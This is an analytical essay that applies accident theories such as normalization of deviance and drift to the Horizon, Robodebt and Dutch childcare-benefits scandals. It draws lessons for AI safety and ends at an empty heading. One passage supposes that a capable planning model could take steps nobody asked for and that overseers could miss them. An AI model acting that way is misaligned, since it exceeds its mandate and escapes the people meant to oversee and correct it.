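# Accident theory applied to government automation scandals, and what it implies for AI safety

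## Accident theory and the three scandals in outline

Accident theory is the part of safety research that explains how ordinary organizations produce disasters. Its founders studied mines, railways, reactors, chemical works and spacecraft. The best-known case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physical cause was a rubber seal that let hot gas escape from a booster rocket in cold weather. Accident theories try to answer the harder question of why flights had continued after engineers saw damage to such seals. They are most useful when no single broken part or culprit accounts for what happened, and when replacing the part or dismissing the manager would leave the next disaster about as likely as before.

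Three governments have since had a different kind of disaster, involving fairly simple software and no explosion: the Post Office Horizon scandal in Britain, Robodebt in Australia and the childcare benefits affair in the Netherlands. In each, a public body demanded money that people did not owe, or owed only in part, and kept demanding it for years despite their protests.

### Systems, losses and hazards

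A sociotechnical system is technology together with the people, rules, incentives and organizations that build, run and oversee it. Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) describes several levels in such a system, from legislators through managers and work planners down to operators. Horizon was accounting software, but the sociotechnical system around it also included the contracts that made postmasters answer for shortfalls, the supplier's engineers, the Post Office's own prosecutors, the civil servants who oversaw the company, and the courts. According to the Institute for Government's *Six lessons government should learn from the Post Office scandal*, when the postmaster Alan Bates complained to the government, it replied that Horizon's integrity was "an operational and contractual matter" for the Post Office. This left the question to the organization with the most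 to lose if Horizon proved unreliable.

A loss is the harm that people want a system to avoid, and a hazard is a state of the system that can lead to it. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (John Thomas, 2013) specifies that a hazard leads to a loss when it combines with a particular set of worst-case conditions in the system's surroundings. The distinction is useful because a hazard can last for years without doing any harm, and an organization can remove a hazard but has little control over outside conditions. In the Horizon case, one hazard was that the Post Office treated a shortfall on the screen as missing money without establishing whether the software had created it. The worst-case condition was a postmaster who could not prove the software wrong, and the loss was a bankruptcy or a prison sentence.

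These definitions don't require physical damage. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) tie a loss to something of value to stakeholders, in a passage reproduced by Eclipse, an open-source software foundation. Leveson (2019) includes damage to reputation and legal entanglements among her examples. Being pursued for a debt that never existed therefore qualifies as a loss. But somebody has to choose which losses a system should prevent, and that choice can exclude some harms from the start. Australian ministers presented Robodebt as a measure to protect the "integrity" of welfare, so it aimed to prevent overpayment, not demands sent to people who owed nothing.

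### What each theory asks

The British sociologist Barry Turner asked why organizations fail to act on warnings they already have. He used the term incubation period for the years before a disaster in which unnoticed or misread warnings accumulate. Charles Perrow, an American sociologist who wrote about the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island, asked whether some systems make accidents unavoidable. He used the term normal accident for one caused by several failures interacting unexpectedly in a complex, tightly coupled system. Tight coupling means that one step follows another so directly that people have little time or slack to stop an error. The British psychologist James Reason asked how one worker's slip becomes a catastrophe. He pointed to latent conditions, which are weaknesses that lie dormant in an organization until they combine with other failures.

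Diane Vaughan, an American sociologist, studied the decision to launch Challenger and asked how a group comes to accept repeated warning signs as normal, a process she named the normalization of deviance. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen argued that pressures such as cost and workload move work toward the limits of safety without anyone deciding to take it there. Surfing Complexity's *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021) reproduces the caption of his best-known diagram, in which behavior under strong pressures "will very likely migrate toward the boundary of acceptable performance". Sidney Dekker developed the idea into drift into failure, slow movement past a safety limit through many small steps that each seemed reasonable at the time. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also influenced by Rasmussen, asks which controls should have kept a system safe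 and why they did not. Her accident model, STAMP, is the basis for STPA, a method for finding hazards in a system, and CAST, a method for analyzing accidents.

A sympathetic reader can make most of these accounts fit a disaster after the fact, so testing them requires asking what evidence would count against them. Normalization requires that people sincerely came to regard a warning sign as acceptable, so private messages in which they called it serious would count against it. Drift requires a tolerably safe starting point. A normal accident requires an interaction that nobody expected, and Turner's account requires warnings that people missed or misread, rather than understood and suppressed. STAMP is harder to refute, because almost any disaster can be described as a failure of control. Its value depends on whether the analysis finds something that the other theories miss.

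### The three scandals

In 1999 the Post Office, a state-owned company, began installing Horizon, an accounting system from the technology firm Fujitsu, in its branches. Software errors made money appear to be missing, and the Post Office used the false figures to demand repayment from postmasters and to prosecute them. According to the first volume of the public inquiry's report (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2025), courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and the Post Office wrongly held many thousands responsible for losses that had never occurred. About 555 claimants won their case against the Post Office in the High Court in 2019. A law to exonerate the convicted followed a television drama about the scandal in 2024 (Southern Riverina News, *Suffering of UK Post Office scandal laid bare in report*). By 30 September 2026 the redress schemes had paid about £1,731 million to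 more than 14,000 claimants (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*).

Robodebt, which the Australian government introduced in 2015, compared tax records with welfare records and automatically issued debt notices where they did not match. It relied on income averaging, which spreads a person's yearly income evenly across every fortnight, so someone who worked for half the year and drew benefits for the other half appeared to have earned income all year. According to Shah's *Australia's Robodebt scheme*, a summary from Oxford's school of government, the scheme wrongly took A$746 million from 381,000 people. The government repaid that money and wrote off debts of A$1.75 billion. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, delivered its final report in July 2023.

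The Dutch tax administration paid parents a benefit towards the cost of childcare. If parents had paid slightly less than their own share of the cost, it could reclaim the whole year's benefit (the "all-or-nothing" reclaim). A statistical risk-classification model scored applications and helped select which ones officials checked. The affair brought down the Dutch government. The cabinet expects to miss its target of finishing the financial redress by the end of 2027, according to Nieuws.nl's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel*. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the State liable for harm suffered by the children of one affected parent. The members of parliament Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) put questions to the government about the ruling in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

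### Why simple software makes a good test

A programmer writes the rules that fixed-rule software follows, so anyone with the code can in principle work out beforehand what it will do with a given input. For a learned model, a training procedure adjusts numerical weights until the model's outputs match a set of examples well enough, and nobody writes down the resulting rule. An analyst can still read the weights of a small statistical model and see which characteristics raise a score, but may not be able to extract a rule that a person could follow from a large model.

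Horizon and Robodebt ran on fixed rules. The Dutch affair had a learned component, but it scored applications for checking, and the demands to repay a full year's benefit came from the law and the way officials applied it. Technical problems often raised in discussions of AI, such as opaque reasoning or behavior that nobody programmed, can therefore explain little of the harm in these cases. Most of it has to be explained by how the organizations worked, and accident theorists say their theories can provide that kind of explanation.

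Software was partly at fault in both Horizon and Robodebt, but it failed in different ways. Horizon had bugs that made it behave in ways its designers did not intend. Robodebt's calculation did what the department wanted, but this was unlawful because entitlement depended on the income a person actually received in each fortnight. Thomas lists "requirements flaws" and "software errors" as separate things for a hazard analysis to catch, and Robodebt is an example of the first and Horizon of the second. Testing the code could have exposed Horizon's defects, but testing against the specification could not have exposed Robodebt's, because the specification itself was wrong.

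Little of the damage to one Dutch family depended on computing, because each step the authorities took would have had the same effect whether a model, a clerk or a tip-off had first drawn attention to the mother's file. According to De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*, an account of the November judgment, the authorities reclaimed, offset or withheld more than €200,000 from her over eight benefit years, some of it rightly. They deducted the debts from her rent and healthcare benefits. In 2017 they seized part of her wages, which left her €1,359 a month out of gross pay of about €3,718. She testified that she lost her home twice, and the State did not dispute it.

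The Institute for Government groups the Dutch affair and Robodebt with Horizon and describes "the very human decisions behind 'technical' failures". That is probably right for these three, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds. People know about these cases because they ended in disaster. Other agencies have presumably matched records and chased debts with software no better than this without ruining anyone. Without comparing them with the three, it is hard to tell which features of the three organizations led to disaster and which are common to every large bureaucracy.

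### The assumption of good faith

Most accident theories start by assuming, with good reason, that the people involved meant no harm. Psych Safety's *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* summarizes Rasmussen's argument that workers never follow rules to the letter, and that "human error" is largely a product of judging them against an idealized description of the task. If every workplace departs from its manual, finding a departure after a disaster proves very little about anyone's character. Investigators also learn more from people who do not expect punishment. Blaming a bad person and looking no further tends to leave the same circumstances in place for the next one.

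The public record of the scandals casts doubt on that premise. Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the British inquiry, concluded that some Fujitsu employees had discovered before the rollout that Horizon could produce false losses. He was also satisfied that a number of senior and junior Post Office staff "knew or, at the very least, should have known" that it could do so, while the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Turner's idea of misread warnings fits staff who should have known and did not, but it does not fit staff who knew and let prosecutors assure courts that the data was reliable. Williams has reserved the supporting evidence for later volumes, and the law on public inquiries bars him from ruling on criminal or civil liability. The Metropolitan Police is also leading a criminal investigation, Operation Olympos, as Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office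 legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports.

In Australia the findings are sharper and narrower. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) investigated six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it, and heard more than 40 witnesses. According to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, the NACC found that one official intentionally misled another department in 2015, while the proposal for a Cabinet committee was being prepared, and that a second intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme, in 2017. It cleared the other four of corrupt conduct as its statute defines it. It did not refer the two for prosecution, because key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal court and the remaining evidence would not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. A theory of gradual acceptance could treat the 2017 deception as a late symptom,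 since it prolonged a scheme that was already running, but not the 2015 deception, which came before Cabinet had approved anything.

Leveson's 2019 definition of an accident covers deliberate harm but doesn't explain the deception in Robodebt. The definition includes "inadvertent and intentional losses", but she describes the intentional kind as "security", a field that mostly deals with attackers working against a system. In Robodebt, people within the system of control deceived those who were supposed to check it.

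A better reply is that deception also has organizational causes and succeeds only in a weak organization. Someone needs a reason to mislead a colleague, and the colleague must have no way of finding out. Even the NACC, which exists to judge individuals, thought that procedural changes should be enough to prevent a recurrence. It made no new recommendations because the government had already carried out the Royal Commission's changes to the budget process and to dealings with the Ombudsman. On that view, one can condemn the two officials and still rely on better procedures to prevent a repeat. The hosts of The Westminster Tradition, an Australian podcast on public administration, have the opposite worry, that processes aimed at individuals may never be adequate to a system failure that hurt so many people.

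Much conduct falls between honest error and deceit. According to De Dagelijkse Standaard, the Hague court held that the State could have foreseen that stacked reclaims would hit the whole family hard, and that it gave too little weight to the children's interests. The court did not need to find that anyone had lied. Accident theory is built on surprise, so it does not easily explain harm that officials could foresee and did not intend, but did not stop.

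### Model-level and institutional explanations

A model-level explanation attributes an AI problem to the model's behavior, while an institutional explanation attributes it to the organizations that build, deploy and oversee the model. For the scandals, one can replace "model" with "software" and ask what would have happened if only the software or only the organizations had been fixed.

Flawless code would have issued the same unlawful debts under Robodebt, so the fault there was fairly clearly institutional. The Horizon case is less clear. Horizon would have produced no false shortfalls without its bugs, but those shortfalls would have been a bookkeeping nuisance, with few if any convictions, if the Post Office had investigated them before accusing anyone. Either repair would have prevented most of the harm, so it is more useful to ask which would have lasted than whether the software or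 the institution was the cause. The history suggests the institutional repair would have. The new version that Fujitsu supplied in 2010 also produced illusory losses. The 2017 version is usually assumed to be far more robust, but Williams now doubts that this assumption is wholly justified. The Post Office went on using Horizon's figures to hold postmasters liable through all three versions.

The claim that AI safety is chiefly a problem of institutions draws on histories like this one, but it also assumes that a well-run organization would be enough, or nearly enough, to keep a capable model safe. A model that can plan and act may take steps that nobody in the organization asked for or foresaw, and competent overseers may not notice them in time. Horizon kept accounts, Robodebt divided annual incomes by the number of fortnights, and the Dutch model produced scores for officials to use, so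 none of the three organizations had to control software that could plan and act.

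## The Post Office Horizon scandal and the gradual acceptance of known errors

The Fujitsu engineers who maintained Horizon knew about many of its faults. They catalogued them, wrote workarounds and fixed a good number, while the Post Office went on treating the system's figures as evidence of theft. Vaughan's normalization of deviance is the obvious theory to apply here, because it concerns organizations that see an anomaly, study it and carry on.

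### Vaughan's account of Challenger

Vaughan set out the theory in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She concluded that managers and engineers at NASA had mostly followed the agency's rules, and that following them had led to the disaster. She had expected to find that managers knowingly broke safety rules to keep to the launch schedule.

Each of the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters came in segments. A pair of rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, sealed each joint between segments, the second ring serving as a backup. The designers assumed that hot gas would not damage the rings. On the second flight, in November 1981, it burned away 0.053 inches of one. Vaughan found that NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, responded to such discoveries with the same sequence of steps:

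1. Engineers saw a signal of danger, such as an eroded ring.
2. Officials formally acknowledged that the risk had gone up.
3. Engineers reviewed the evidence, with tests and calculations.
4. Officials formally decided to accept the risk.
5. NASA launched again.

In the 1984 review, the sequence turned a design violation into an expected event. After finding more erosion, Thiokol's engineers calculated that hot gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of a ring. In laboratory tests, a ring with 0.095 inches missing still held at about three times the booster's working pressure. These figures gave an eroded ring a safety margin, and erosion within the limit no longer counted as a reason not to fly. Each safe return seemed to confirm the calculation. In 1985 the engineers found a joint where gas had burned through the first ring and damaged the backup. NASA then placed a formal constraint on launches,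 and the manager of the booster project waived it for each later flight. Vaughan first thought the waivers broke the rules, then learned that NASA's procedures allowed them.

She gave three reasons why the sequence kept repeating. One was the culture of the work group, in which each decision to accept erosion became a precedent for the next. Another was production pressure, which people had absorbed so thoroughly that they saw keeping to schedule as part of good engineering and did not need to be ordered to do it. The third was what she called structural secrecy. Specialization, hierarchy and the habit of summarizing meant that senior people received conclusions without the doubts about them, even though nobody was hiding anything. The signals were also hard to interpret at the time, because flights with damage alternated with flights without it and frequent damage came to look routine.

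The night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F. NASA's managers challenged their data, and Thiokol's own managers then reversed the recommendation. In Vaughan's account, the engineers lost the argument under standards they accepted, because they could not quantify their concern.

### One Horizon fault, step by step

Fraser (2019), the High Court judge who tried the postmasters' case, noted in *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”* that Horizon handled about six million transactions a day but did little beyond adding up money and stock. The hard part was recording each transaction exactly once across thousands of branches.

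The Dalmellington fault, named after a small Scottish town, affected postmasters who also ran "outreach" services, such as half a day a week in a van or a village hall. In October 2015 the Dalmellington postmaster tried to record a transfer of £8,000 in cash to an outreach branch. Horizon ran one script when a user logged on and another when it logged out a user automatically. The log-out script did not close the log-on script properly, so the log-on script stayed on Horizon's list of incomplete processes. When the postmaster logged back in and entered the transfer, Horizon treated it as unfinished because the list was not empty. The delivery screen stayed up with the Enter key still working, and each press recorded the £8,000 again and printed another receipt. The postmaster pressed Enter three more times, so Horizon recorded £32,000 although only £8,000 had moved, and the accounts were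 wrong by £24,000.

Fujitsu then searched its records and found 112 possible occurrences since 2010, 65 of them in the first year. Only one had led to a call to its specialist support team. In 108 cases, either the Post Office had issued a "transaction correction", an adjustment to the branch's accounts, or the postmaster had reversed the duplicate entry. The Post Office argued that two of the other four, for £25,000 and £2,500, came from cash pouches with duplicate barcodes. Fraser observed that nobody seemed to have asked the two postmasters. On the evidence before him, no postmaster had to pay for this fault in the end.

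The Dalmellington fault ruined no one, but it shows how an error could last for five years while staff kept correcting its effects. Each duplicate looked like a clerk's mistake, and staff treated it as one. The Post Office's own barrister argued that an outsider could not have told the software error from a human one. Fraser thought this helped the postmasters' case, because nothing visible distinguished an honest user from a careless one.

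An earlier fault shows how little work an investigation might have taken. In 2011 old records resurfaced in some branches' accounts and created false gains and losses. The two branches with the largest discrepancies told the Post Office, which wrote the sums off and did not ask Fujitsu to look further. The fault recurred a year later. An affected branch reported it to Fujitsu on 25 February 2013, and its engineers found the cause three days later. One branch's false loss came to £9,799.88.

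Some of Horizon's safeguards did not work. The system was supposed to check whether a branch had already booked in a pouch of cash before accepting it at a second counter. The programmers had given the pouch's identifier the wrong name in the database query, so the check never found an earlier entry and Horizon accepted the duplicate. *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (Fraser, 2019), an appendix to the main judgment, lists 29 headings covering problems between 1999 and 2018. Several of these problems had no effect on branch accounts, so fewer than 29 could have made money appear to be missing.

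### What Fujitsu recorded and what it could change

Fujitsu's support staff opened a ticket, called a PEAK, for each incident. When they recognized a recurring problem, they also described its symptoms and how to handle it in the known-error log. They were often frank in these entries. A 2005 entry about a fault in recording cash sent out of a branch mentioned a possible bug in the code. The developers left the code unchanged because the problem was rare and the repair risky. That may have been reasonable engineering, since a bad fix can do more damage than a rare fault. But a rare fault matters more when a prosecutor relies on the output, and nothing in the entry suggests that anyone considered this.

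Fujitsu could also find errors that postmasters had missed. Jason Coyne, the postmasters' computing expert, and Robert Worden, the Post Office's, compared their findings for the court in the *Second joint statement of Jason Coyne and Dr Robert Worden*. They reported that a 2010 fault known as the receipts and payments mismatch affected about 60 branch accounts. Worden commented that Fujitsu could identify the branches and the amounts even where the postmaster had reported nothing. A postmaster might easily miss the fault because the discrepancy disappeared from the branch's screen but remained in the central accounts.

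Postmasters had no access to the log. During the group litigation the Post Office resisted disclosing it and disputed its relevance, although the experts later relied on it heavily.

For years the Post Office also told the public that nobody could alter a branch's records remotely. *What went wrong with Horizon*, an article on Bentham's Gaze, a blog by security researchers at University College London, quotes the main judgment on this point. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu employee, testified that support staff could insert transactions into a branch's accounts, and that he had done so himself. Fujitsu's witnesses denied it, and Worden wrote that he had "established" that Roll was wrong. Fujitsu conceded the point after Roll's second witness statement. Staff could insert a transaction without the postmaster knowing, and it would look like the postmaster's own.

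It was difficult to show afterwards who had done what. Fujitsu began logging its most privileged users in October 2009, but until 2015 the logs recorded only when they logged on and off. More support staff than necessary had the most powerful permissions. Even without tampering, the data investigators consulted could mislead them. In 2012 a postmaster at Lepton, in Yorkshire, repaid £76.09 after the Post Office's records showed that he had reversed a customer's bill payment. He denied it and brought in a forensic accountant. Fujitsu's more complete audit data showed that he had not reversed the payment.

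### The prosecutions and the presumption about computers

The Post Office prosecuted in its own name, so the company that claimed to have lost the money also investigated the suspects and took them to court. Counts of the cases vary, partly because other authorities, including the Crown Prosecution Service, brought some of them. Rowe, in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*, gives more than 700 convictions between 1999 and 2015, and about 1,000 wrongful prosecutions. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*, which reports the inquiry's first volume, says that roughly 1,000 people were prosecuted, all but 50 to 60 were convicted, and 236 went to prison.

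A change in English law made it easier to prosecute postmasters using Horizon records. Under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a party relying on a computer record in a criminal case had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule with effect from April 2000, while the Post Office was still installing Horizon in its branches. Courts fell back on an older presumption that a machine was in order unless someone produced evidence that it was not. The prosecution had to prove the machine's reliability only after the accused had raised a doubt about it. Postmasters could deny taking the missing money, but the evidence that would have raised a proper doubt was in Fujitsu's logs, which only the Post Office and Fujitsu could access.

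There is a decent argument for some such presumption, because no amount of testing can show that a large program is free of faults, and courts would struggle if every bank statement or phone record needed an expert to vouch for it. Replying to a reader of the Bentham's Gaze article, its author suggests a narrower remedy: Horizon might have been good enough to guide investigations if prosecutors had also needed independent evidence of a crime. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption.

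The presumption would have done much less harm if the Post Office had met its duty to disclose material that could help the defence. In *Hamilton and others v Post Office* in April 2021, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. The judges held that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability or disclose what it knew, and had in effect left defendants to prove that no money was missing. In the cases that depended on Horizon, they found the prosecutions an affront to the public conscience, which is a much graver finding than that the trials were unfair.

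### What the inquiry, the police and the redress schemes have established

Volume 1 of the inquiry's report, which Williams published on 8 July 2025, found that staff at both companies knew, or should have known, that Horizon could show false losses, but it dealt mainly with human impact and redress. NZ Herald's *Inquiry reveals Post Office scandal drove 13 people to suicide* reports that at least 59 people told the inquiry they had contemplated suicide, and that ten of them attempted it. Williams condemned "wholly unacceptable behaviour" by individuals at both companies and, from time to time, by the companies themselves. He did not name the individuals. According to The Independent's *First Post Office inquiry report stops short of attributing blame*, Paula Vennells, the Post Office's former chief executive, told the inquiry that she had been "too trusting" and had no sense of any conspiracy.

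Volume 2 has not been published. In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, Williams (2026) explained that he will publish Volumes 2 to 6 together because a reader cannot properly understand the events in Volumes 2 to 5 separately. On 8 July 2026 he was "still some months away", and the report was unpublished when the police gave their latest update at the end of November. Anyone applying an accident theory to Horizon therefore has to rely on court judgments, documents and testimony, without the chairman's findings on who knew what and when.

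According to Rowe, the police have more than 50 people of interest and are focusing on 15 suspects, 12 of whom they have interviewed under caution. Commander Stephen Clayman said earlier in 2026 that he would need 210 investigators to have files ready for charging decisions by late 2027 or early 2028. He has 135 and hopes for 200 by April.

Redress is further along, and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade reports that the schemes have settled 87% of the claims received. The scheme for people with convictions closes to new submissions on 31 July 2027, and new independent reviews are opening for some postmasters who accepted a fixed sum or received no offer of one. The deadline for applying to the shortfall scheme, for people who repaid false losses, was 31 January 2026, according to Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly*. In June 2026 a parliamentary committee pressed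 ministers to clear the shortfall scheme's remaining claims by the end of the year and urged Fujitsu to make an interim payment at once, according to Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* (2026).

### Matching Horizon to Vaughan's sequence

Signals of danger are easy to find. In February 2007, a faulty software release left 49 branches with a cash imbalance, and the help desk took 526 calls about it. As with the O-rings, many signals were ambiguous on their own, because a shortfall could come from theft, a miscount, a customer given too much change, or a fault in Horizon.

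The formal acknowledgment of risk fits the Horizon case less well. An entry in the known-error log officially recorded a fault in the software. NASA's engineers recorded an eroded O-ring as a risk to the shuttle, in documents that went to the people deciding whether to fly. There was no comparable route for passing warnings from Fujitsu's log to the Post Office's prosecutors that a fault might affect a particular defendant.

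The two cases differ most in how problems were reviewed. NASA's engineers had to defend the O-rings with test data at several levels of launch review, before people whose job was to ask hostile questions. The Post Office tended to ask Fujitsu whether Horizon was working. The judgment on an earlier trial in the same litigation, *Post Office Group Litigation*, considers the complaint of a Mrs Stubbs, whose member of parliament had been promised a full investigation. As far as the evidence showed, the investigation consisted of Fujitsu asserting that there was "nothing wrong with the kit".

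The choice not to repair the 2005 fault was a decision to accept the risk, and writing off the 2011 discrepancies without asking what caused them was arguably another. Both fit the theory well, since they look like sensible administration by people who meant no harm.

Horizon ran every day, so the nearest equivalent to a shuttle launch is a prosecution, a deliberate act on a known date before which somebody had a legal duty to examine the evidence. That gives around 1,000 occasions on which the Post Office or another prosecutor might have stopped. The feedback from them was worse than NASA's. Engineers could measure the O-rings from a returning shuttle. The Post Office learned nothing about Horizon from a conviction, though it could look like confirmation that the figures were right, particularly when a frightened defendant had pleaded guilty to a lesser charge.

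Structural secrecy fits the case best. Fujitsu knew about faults, the Post Office knew about debts, and each postmaster knew about only their own branch. Even if everyone had been honest, the pattern would probably have gone unnoticed for some time.

### Withheld evidence

Vaughan described people who followed their group's norms and reported what they found to the officials the rules required them to inform. Her theory doesn't easily account for some people around Horizon, who seem to have understood what disclosure would do and avoided it.

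In August 2010 Rod Ismay, a senior manager at the Post Office, wrote a defence of Horizon for his colleagues. He warned that the company would have to disclose any independent review in court, and that it would have to suspend every prosecution if it showed any doubt about its own system. That autumn, staff from the Post Office and Fujitsu met about the receipts and payments mismatch. Their notes include the risks that wider knowledge of it could affect court cases over Horizon's data and help branches blame the system for later discrepancies. In October 2010 a jury in Guildford convicted the postmaster Seema Misra of theft, and she went to prison while pregnant. In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, told it that its expert witness from Fujitsu had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of. The convicted postmasters did not learn of this advice until their appeals,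 more than seven years later.

What people wrote privately in these documents counts against normalization, because people who had come to regard the faults as harmless would have had less reason to worry about a court hearing of them. But an innocent reading deserves some weight. Someone convinced that Horizon was basically sound, and that most defendants were thieves, could have seen a bug affecting 60 branches as a distraction that defence lawyers would exploit. Normalization could explain how that conviction formed. It does not excuse the silence, because the duty of disclosure exists so that what the defence sees does not depend on the prosecutor's confidence in the case.

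The duty to disclose evidence also limits how far the theory can stretch. Vaughan's most surprising finding was that the apparent violations at NASA were permitted under its rules, whereas a prosecutor who withholds evidence breaks the rules. Withholding evidence may have become a norm among the Post Office's lawyers and investigators, but if any habit, lawful or not, counts as normalization, the theory cannot be proved wrong. It is more useful when applied to particular groups. It fits the support staff who recorded faults and worked around them, and quite possibly the accounting staff who issued corrections. It fits badly with anyone who read Clarke's advice and did not tell the people in prison or with criminal records. Williams has not yet ruled on how many people did this.

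In *Normalisation, Drift and Inversion*, a paper for the Institute of Strategic Risk Management, Fox tries to account for this by adding stages. An organization first tolerates harm, then drifts from its purpose through small, defensible delays. In the final stage, inversion, its incentives work against its stated purpose, so that people are worse off for raising a concern than for ignoring it, and critics look like threats. Fox argues that Horizon fits this sequence especially clearly. Inversion describes the reasoning in the 2010 documents well.

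The order is doubtful, however, because if some Fujitsu employees knew before the rollout that Horizon could show false losses, and the Post Office depended on its figures from the start, the incentives may have been inverted from the beginning. The trouble may even predate Horizon. Lloyd reports in *Post Office scandal* that a 2024 review by the consultancy Kroll found that Capture, software some branches used between 1992 and 2000, was also likely to be faulty, and that Capture users now have their own redress scheme. Fox offers the framework as an early-warning tool, but his analysis of Horizon doesn't test that claim, since he applied the framework after the outcome was known.

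### Perrow's complaint about culture and power

Perrow made a more basic objection in the afterword to the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*: Vaughan's account substituted culture for power. On the night before the Challenger launch, managers pressed the engineers under them until the recommendation changed. Perrow saw this as an exercise of organizational power, and he thought talk of shared understandings obscured it.

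The complaint is stronger for Horizon than for Challenger. The Post Office wrote the contract, held the accounts, employed the investigators and chose whom to prosecute. Postmasters often paid because the alternative was losing the branch or facing a charge. Explaining the scandal by what people had come to regard as normal leaves out the Post Office's power to impose its version of events.

Vaughan has a reasonable answer for Challenger. Her book traces production pressure to decisions by Congress, the White House and NASA's leaders, so her account does include power, which acts through what engineers took for granted. Power may explain who won the argument the night before the launch, but it does little to explain the previous four years, when the engineers closest to the O-rings helped build the case for flying with eroded ones.

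A similar answer for Horizon would be that power explains who paid for the shortfalls but not why the Post Office believed they were real. The 2011 write-offs give this some support, because a company intent on extracting money wouldn't have written off its two largest discrepancies. The conflicting accounts of remote access are evidence against it. Fujitsu's support staff changed branch accounts remotely as part of their work, but its witnesses later told a court that such changes were impossible. If everyone at Fujitsu had come to see remote access as ordinary maintenance, nobody there would have had a reason to deny it, though a witness who had never used it may have believed it was impossible.

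## Robodebt: gradual drift or a scheme unlawful from the start

Unlike Horizon, Robodebt made the calculation its owners wanted, so we need to explain how a government department came to want it. One account is that officials stretched an old and fairly harmless practice until it hurt people. Another is that colleagues warned them before the launch that the scheme needed a new law, and some officials hid the problem from those who could have stopped it. The evidence supports parts of both accounts, for different people and different years.

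### How averaging creates a debt

Each fortnight's benefit depends on that fortnight's earnings, but the tax data gave only a yearly total, which Robodebt divided by 26.

This example uses round numbers rather than real benefit rates. A person earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and earns nothing for the next 13. They draw a benefit of A$500 a fortnight only while out of work. The rules let them earn A$100 a fortnight with no effect on the benefit (the free area), and reduce the benefit by 50 cents for each dollar above that (the taper).

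| A$ per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | 2,000 | 0 |
| Averaged earnings | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Benefit paid | 0 | 500 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | 0 | 500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | none claimed | 50 |
| Debt the system claims | 0 | 450 |

For each fortnight on benefit, the system claims 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$450. Over 13 fortnights that comes to A$5,850, or 90% of the benefits the person received, although they owe nothing.

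The arithmetic is correct, but nobody can tell from the yearly total alone whether a person owes money. A second person might also earn A$26,000 in the year, at a steady A$1,000 a fortnight, and draw the benefit for 13 fortnights without declaring the work. That person does owe A$5,850. A mismatch with the tax data was a fair reason to ask people about their earnings, but Robodebt treated it as proof of a debt when they did not reply or could not prove otherwise. Because the scheme reached back to the 2010–11 tax year, people could have to show that they had earned nothing in a particular fortnight five years earlier.

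### From last resort to default

Welfare agencies began matching their records against outside income data and averaging income more than 30 years ago, according to *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's full report on the six people referred by the Royal Commission. Until 2015, an experienced officer first asked employers for records and talked to the recipient, and averaged income only when nobody could supply fortnightly details. The practice apparently led to few overestimates and few complaints. That is weak evidence of accuracy, since people without payslips would have struggled to spot a mistake, but the method was at least used in few cases.

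The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits and checked claims, could investigate fewer than 30,000 cases a year. In October 2014 its analysts counted 866,857 uninvestigated income mismatches from three tax years, nearly 29 years' work at that rate. Staff in its compliance branch had been looking since early 2014 for a way to skip the investigation. They planned to show recipients the tax data, leave them to correct it, and use averaging if they did not. A minute from June 2014 acknowledged that policy allowed averaging only as a last resort, but claimed that the legislation was no barrier. One of the department's lawyers worried about the accuracy of any debt figures in the letters. The proposed solution was to "refer to possible debt, don't quote values".

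The department also had some idea of how averaging would affect the totals. In a test on 2010–11 data, 94% of cases came out as overpayments. A December 2014 paper covering all 866,857 records estimated that averaging increased debts by about 13%.

The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, thought the idea was bad. On 7 November 2014 one of its policy officials advised that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation and that nobody could defend the resulting debts before a tribunal. Two of his colleagues later testified that they had found the proposal laughable, or bad enough to make them want to swear, but neither told Human Services. On 18 December an in-house lawyer formally advised, in a single cautious sentence, that such a debt "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework".

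By late January 2015 Human Services knew of the objection. On 12 February it sent a brief to Scott Morrison, the minister for social services and later prime minister, who authorized further work eight days later. On 26 February Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, said the way of calculating income could not change without legislation, which the NACC calls her "bottom line". The next day Mark Withnell, the Human Services manager responsible for compliance, told two of Wilson's officials that the revised proposal would not use averaging. He also wrote in the cabinet paper that the method of assessing income would stay the same, but averaging remained in the plan. On 25 March a cabinet committee approved the measure, one of 51 in the portfolio's budget submission. The committee's papers did not mention that the measure might need a new law.

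### The scheme and its cost

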